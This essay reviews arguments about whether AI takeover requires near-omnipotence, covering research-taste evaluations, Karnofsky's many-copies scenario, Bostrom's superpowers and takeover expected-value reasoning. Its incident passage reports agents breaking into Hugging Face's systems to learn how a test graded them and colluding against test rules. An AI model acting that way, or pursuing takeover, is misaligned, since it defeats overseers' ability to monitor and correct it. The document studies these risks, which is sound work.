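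A good researcher also has to choose which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran it, with up to 40 hours on a single chip. The study recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 lies above 1, which supports a real lead, but it is too wide to establish the lead's size precisely.

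The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results still doubles about every 15 months. Recent models' speed has therefore improved much faster than their quality, which is the same distinction between speed and height as in the growth model.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to check 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas, and it found none with a component new to the scientific literature. The human experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention. *TasteVal* also gives researchers a clear score to aim for, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

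*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that human researchers went on to write. The AI systems often picked the same problems but seldom the same concrete approach, and using up to 17 times as many proposals closed little of the gap. This is weak evidence that the systems have bad judgement, since an AI with better ideas than people would also fail to match them. But it suggests that running more copies of an AI is a poor substitute for using a more capable one.

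One of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests shows why even excellent researchers would still need experiments. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Repeating some experiments with only the random starting values changed gave different scores, so no forecaster could predict every score exactly. On their scale, the best possible forecaster would be wrong by at least 0.21 on average, while always predicting no change from the last score would be wrong by 0.61. The models' average error is about halfway between the two. A better model could skip more experiments by predicting their results, but it could not skip them all.

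### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that, for the feedback to sustain itself, effective research effort would have to grow by about 17% for every one-point rise on an index of AI capability. The estimate so far is about 9%.

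That estimate leaves out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it, progress became self-sustaining under most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI directed all the research and none of the money went to people. If a third of spending still went to human researchers and more than about 30% went to experiments, progress did not sustain itself at all. So a few tasks that only people can do might be enough to prevent an explosion, and nobody knows which tasks those will be.

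### Which version the argument needs

The argument doesn't need the physics-limited version. Premises 3 and 4 require AI to keep improving well past human level, but that improvement could stop at a finite ceiling far below what physics permits. An AI could also write a better training program without being able to predict next year's hurricanes or recover lost evidence.

The argument does need a strong form of the human-relative version, and skill at AI research alone may not be enough to support it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better only at tests of AI research from AI that gets better at a wide range of valuable work. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods master fields where a computer cannot check the answers. An explosion could therefore produce machines that far surpass people at mathematics, programming and chip design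 but are only slightly better at politics or long-term strategy. Full superintelligence requires the gains from AI research to carry over to skills that are hard to test, but most of the evidence for an explosion comes from easily tested ones.

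## Does the case for catastrophic risk need near-omnipotence?

An AI only has to beat humanity to take control of the world, not do everything that physics allows, so even machines that barely surpassed people at politics might be dangerous. The case for catastrophe therefore rests on the human-relative version of the claim, which is much weaker than near-omnipotence but still far from certain.

### Where power enters the argument

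Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI into three steps before criticising each of them:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

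The AI's power matters mainly in step 3. The literal version of near-omnipotence would make that step certain, but it is false. The physics-limited version is not quite enough by itself, because it sets no limit on how long the AI might take, and people could switch off an AI that needed a century to prepare. The human-relative version is enough for step 3.

Even a proof of near-omnipotence would leave the first two steps unproven. Suppose someone thinks step 1 is 80% likely, step 2 is 50% likely if step 1 is true, and step 3 is 50% likely if both are. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. If the AI were all-powerful, step 3 would rise to 100%, but the chance of catastrophe would rise only to 40%.

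Some definitions of superintelligence already contain most of step 3. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the danger, describes it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including "economic, scientific, and military ones". An AI with more military capacity than humanity could defeat humanity almost by definition. The prediction left to defend is that AI will reach that level. Part of the evidence *The Problem* gives is Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. It also says that a drastic enough policy response could prevent a catastrophe, so it doesn't treat the outcome as already beyond human control.

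### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others combined a "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence*, he describes "cognitive superpowers" that could give an AI such a lead. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, summarises them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). The AI could:

- do research that leads to much better AI
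- break into computer systems around the world
- manipulate people
- make a great deal of money
- plan better than any human
- develop cheap weapons that can overpower armies

All of these superpowers are defined relative to human ability. An AI that planned much better than its opponents would have the planning superpower, even if chaos kept it from predicting events more than a few weeks ahead. The first superpower is the most important because an AI that began with only that one might use it to acquire the others, if its progress carried over to them.

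Superpowers do not give an AI a decisive strategic advantage if its rivals have them too. Suppose one company's AI is six months ahead of the next company's. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, which is probably too little to defeat everyone else. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. So whether one system could get far enough ahead depends heavily on how fast AI is improving at the time, not only on how capable the system eventually becomes.

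Even a large lead in one technology may not be decisive. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not take over the world. Its leaders did not try to, and they might have failed if they had, because they had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was enormous.

### Small advantages and the conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might not need anything as dramatic as Bostrom's list. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that even small intellectual advantages "can compound extremely quickly". They point out that some groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have dominated others through modest leads in science, technology and planning, without having noticeably different brains.

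A larger advantage compounds faster. Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of humanity's resources. If the ratio of its resources to humanity's grows by 10% a year, the AI will catch up in about 72 years. If the ratio doubles every year, it will catch up in about ten. Rivals can slow this by copying whatever gave the AI its advantage.

Historians such as Matthew Restall object that describing the conquest of Mexico as a few people defeating millions leaves out most of what happened. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1520, however, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. When Cortés returned, he had tens of thousands of indigenous allies who wanted to end Aztec rule, and smallpox had killed a large share of the city's people. Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with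 168 men, arrived as a civil war was ending.

The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 about 300 Spaniards marched into Florida under Pánfilo de Narváez, and only four survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their territory free of Spanish rule for centuries.

These objections weaken the comparison as evidence for the power of intelligence. Cortés was not obviously cleverer than his opponents, and his ships and steel came from a civilisation that had been developing them for centuries. An AI would start with much the same technology as the people it faced. But the history supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, because Cortés needed neither near-omnipotence nor an army of his own. He could exploit existing divisions, and humanity is divided today.

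### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky's main argument does not assume superintelligence. On Cold Takes, he imagines AI that is only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely from a computer, and asks what would happen if an enormous number of copies worked together against humanity.

His estimate of the number relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run

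10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ copy-seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year.

That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year, so 317 million copies running continuously would do the work of about 1.4 billion people. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

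The result depends heavily on how much computing power a copy is assumed to need. If each copy needed 100 times as much, there would be only about three million copies at first. Karnofsky was also imagining AI that arrived around 2036, and if it arrived earlier, there would probably be fewer chips to run it on. But his argument doesn't require an exact number of copies, as long as the population can grow quickly.

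An obvious reply is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubts it would stop a very large population of them, especially if the systems people relied on for help had joined them. Some people expect AIs owned by different companies and governments to keep one another in check, but he answers that this would not protect humanity if the AIs cooperated against people.

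The argument depends on cooperation more than on intelligence. Soldiers could overthrow almost any government if they all acted together, but they rarely do, partly because none of them knows who else would join. Copies of one AI might find it easier to trust one another, because they would probably reason alike. Systems from different developers might not, and some might side with people.

Recent incidents show that AI agents can cooperate in ways nobody wants. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how a test was grading them. In other incidents, agents communicated with one another although the rules of their tests forbade it. These incidents don't show that agents would cooperate for years towards a goal as large as defeating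 humanity.

### Does human power come from individual intelligence?

Grace doubts the common argument that humans dominate other species because each human is more intelligent, and that a more intelligent machine would therefore dominate humans. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge people have shared and saved over many generations, and from the many people who cooperate with him.

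If Grace is right, an AI slightly smarter than any human should not be able to match what a whole society can do. Building the first atomic bombs took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. Grace concludes that a small number of somewhat superhuman systems probably could not take over the world quickly.

This objection works well against the idea of a lone genius in a box, but less well against Karnofsky's argument, in which the AIs are themselves a society. Grace also guesses that AI would be better than people at learning from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks the danger depends on how much thinking AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. A group of AIs only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but one as capable as a million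 human civilisations probably could.

Her next objection is that intelligence is only one advantage among many. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might have none of them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is a useful but modest gain, and the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in politics.

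Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that human brains are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much, and the same reply would apply here. Grace answers this kind of argument with the example of chess, where the gap between the best and worst human players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. AI reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. In Go, by contrast, AI crossed the professional range in about a year. Neither game is much evidence of how a large difference in intelligence affects politics or war, where players can gain allies and change the rules.

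Grace also argues that the case for catastrophe would prove too much if it applied to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what people want and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end civilisation. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or resign, and that a corporation can't make a thousand copies of its best engineer. These differences are important, but Grace is right that the argument should include them instead of relying on intelligence and bad goals alone.

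Despite her objections, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### Would taking over be worth it?

Outside step 3, near-omnipotence matters only because it affects what an AI would want to do. Grace notes that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but it is a ridiculous way to look for a partner because it would be extremely hard. An all-powerful AI could take control effortlessly, so almost any goal would give it a reason to do so, whereas an AI that might fail would have to weigh that risk.

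Suppose an AI can achieve a result worth 1 by working within human rules. If it tries to take over, it gets V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With probability p of success, trying is worthwhile only if

pV > 1, or p > 1/V.

If complete control would make the result only 20% better, V is 1.2 and the AI should not try to take control unless its chance of success is above 83%. If control would make the result 100 times better, a chance above 1% is enough. An AI that wants to run a warehouse well is more like the first case, and one that wants as much of something as possible is more like the second.

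An AI that is far from omnipotent could therefore still be dangerous, but the danger depends more on its goals. Grace thinks many goals might not justify a takeover attempt. A defender of the original argument can reply that one system with an unlimited goal might be enough, and that the chance of success will rise as AI improves. The calculation also assumes that the AI compares its options carefully, but a badly designed one might attempt a takeover even when the odds are poor.

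### Long plans and short steps

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect superintelligence to have its biggest advantages in short-term tasks, because chaos and other uncertainty limit long-term planning. They consider their claims unproven but more likely true than false.

Later measurements fit this view fairly well. AI has far surpassed people at proving theorems, where a computer can check the proofs, but has only matched the best human forecasters at predicting world events. If taking over the world required a brilliant twenty-year plan, these results would be somewhat reassuring.

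An AI might instead win a series of short contests. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If any failure ends the project, it succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the AI can retry each failed step once, the chance of failing a step falls to 0.25% and the project succeeds about 95% of the time, even though the AI's foresight is no better.

If the first failure alerts people and they shut the system down, it gets no further attempts and its chance of success is back to 36%. The risk then depends mainly on how quickly people would notice and respond, which Barak and Edelman's distinction between short and long plans doesn't settle.

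Some dangerous abilities also have short horizons. In computer hacking, for example, an attacker soon learns whether an attack has worked. In September 2026 Amodei warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (reported in Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Even if he was right, controlling the internet would fall far short of controlling the physical world, let alone near-omnipotence.

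Franzen is more worried about people who use AI to oppress or kill other people. That threat requires less capable AI than a takeover does. A government already has police, money and legal authority, so it could gain power over its citizens from an AI that merely made surveillance cheaper.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly. They want to reform institutions such as regulators, and to make society better able to withstand and recover from the harm AI does. They see making AI pursue the right goals as only one of several defences.

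They criticise people who think superintelligence would remove every obstacle to change. On that view, they write, questions about laws and organisations don't matter "because superintelligence is all powerful". They add that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this view. But their example of it is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which lists the obstacles they accuse such writers of ignoring. The industry critics' case doesn't require an all-powerful AI either, so showing that AI has limits does not refute it.

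Kapoor and colleagues have a better argument when they point to what AI still can't do. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. An AI that can't yet write a good paper on its own is probably not ready to run a campaign against humanity. However, this evidence is about the systems of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI to keep improving quickly.

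Resilience would help most against harms that leave people able to recover. A society with good backups could survive a cyberattack and be better prepared for the next one. Step 3 of Grace's argument describes a loss that people might never be able to reverse, so the defences would have to work before the loss occurred. They would also have to keep up with an opponent that improves every year, perhaps while the institutions come to rely on AI.

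Kapoor and Narayanan think that there will be warning signs before serious trouble. They argue that the attack on Hugging Face supports this view, because people noticed and publicised the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. That is encouraging, but any incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that in their earlier work they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

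Narayanan and Kapoor's critics have also made weaker points. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their original essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. People may well want that, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is wrong.

### Strategies nobody can foresee

These arguments all concern advantages that people can describe. Another common argument is that a superintelligence would win by a method nobody has thought of. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky uses the example of an air conditioner shown to someone in 1517 to illustrate how this could happen.

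Yudkowsky calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability". People could not recognise the strategy as a solution even if somebody described it to them in advance, because it depends on facts about the world that they don't know. By contrast, a chess player who fails to predict a move may still understand it as soon as somebody explains the threat.

Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument using a chimpanzee that climbs a tree to escape humans. The chimpanzee might feel safe because it cannot imagine arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. People might be equally wrong about what would keep them safe from a superintelligence.

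Alexander also describes a reply, which is that the step from chimpanzees to humans may have been unusual because humans can imagine things they can't build. Nobody can make a starship, but people have told stories about starships for decades and would recognize one if it arrived. A superintelligence might then mostly do things that people have already thought of, and few of its methods would be as foreign to us as a helicopter is to a chimpanzee. The air conditioner is some evidence against this reply, since a person in 1517 could easily imagine a cool house but not the mechanism. People today may likewise be able to imagine the result of a strategy but not how it would work.

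*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, argues that if people can do surprising things, an AI could do things that would surprise us even more. It gives several human examples. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a 19-foot picture of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows. Magnus Carlsen has played ten chess games at once blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.

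Readers raised good objections to the examples. Guzmán had money and loyal associates, and his brother ran much of the business while he was in prison. The bank robbers may have seen that surrender was in their interest. Strong chess players often find blindfold play easier than outsiders expect, and a camera can do what Wiltshire did. Most of the examples show what one person can do in a narrow field after years of practice, and none of those people came close to ruling the world.

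One commenter answered that a single AI might have all these skills and use them many times at once. Another agreed that this would be dangerous but pointed out that it assumes most of what the essay was meant to prove. AI models already have broader knowledge than any person, but the essay gives less reason to think that an AI could combine the best negotiator's persuasiveness with a drug lord's connections, because connections are not a skill it could copy.

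### What the argument from surprise can support

The air conditioner and the helicopter are good reasons to think that any list of threats from AI is incomplete. Someone designing safeguards should therefore do more than block every attack she can think of. She could also limit what the AI can affect, which protects against some attacks nobody has imagined.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into defending against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They complain that people in AI safety assume an "endless list of risks" and therefore treat uncontrolled agents as inherently catastrophic. Their approach makes it easier to decide where to spend money and to check whether a defence works. But it offers less protection against dangers nobody anticipated, as their own surprise about cybersecurity shows. A company could combine the two approaches by limiting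 an AI's access while also preparing for the attacks it expects.

The argument from surprise can't show that any particular feat is likely. Suppose someone in 1517 had listed wonders that seemed impossible: a cold room in summer, a voice that carries across the ocean, a potion that prevents death and a wheel that turns forever without a push. People have since achieved the first two by methods that nobody in 1517 could have understood. They have not found the potion, and physics rules out the wheel if it has to do useful work. Someone who knew in 1517 that the future would be surprising still couldn't have told which items on the list would come true.

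Unknown facts can also help the defenders. A superintelligence might discover an unexpected weapon, but it might equally discover that its preferred plan fails for a reason nobody knew. People might find new defences with the help of other AI systems. The conclusion that surprises would favour the attacker needs a further argument, for example that an attacker has to succeed only once.

If used carelessly, the argument can also protect a claim from all evidence. Suppose experts search for a way an AI could carry out some feat, and they think they would have a 60% chance of finding one if it existed and no chance if it didn't. If they find nothing, the odds that the feat is possible should fall to 40% of what they were. Someone could insist that the odds shouldn't change, because the method would always be beyond human understanding and the experts would have found nothing either way. But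 on that view, the search could never have supported the claim either.

People can sometimes reasonably predict who will win without knowing how. Few people can predict Stockfish's next move, but anyone can predict that it will beat a grandmaster who starts with the same pieces. That confidence comes from a long record of games, not from its moves being hard to predict. No such record exists for contests between an AI and a whole society, so a forecast has to rely on things people can at least estimate, such as how many copies of the AI there would be, what they could access and how soon anyone would notice.
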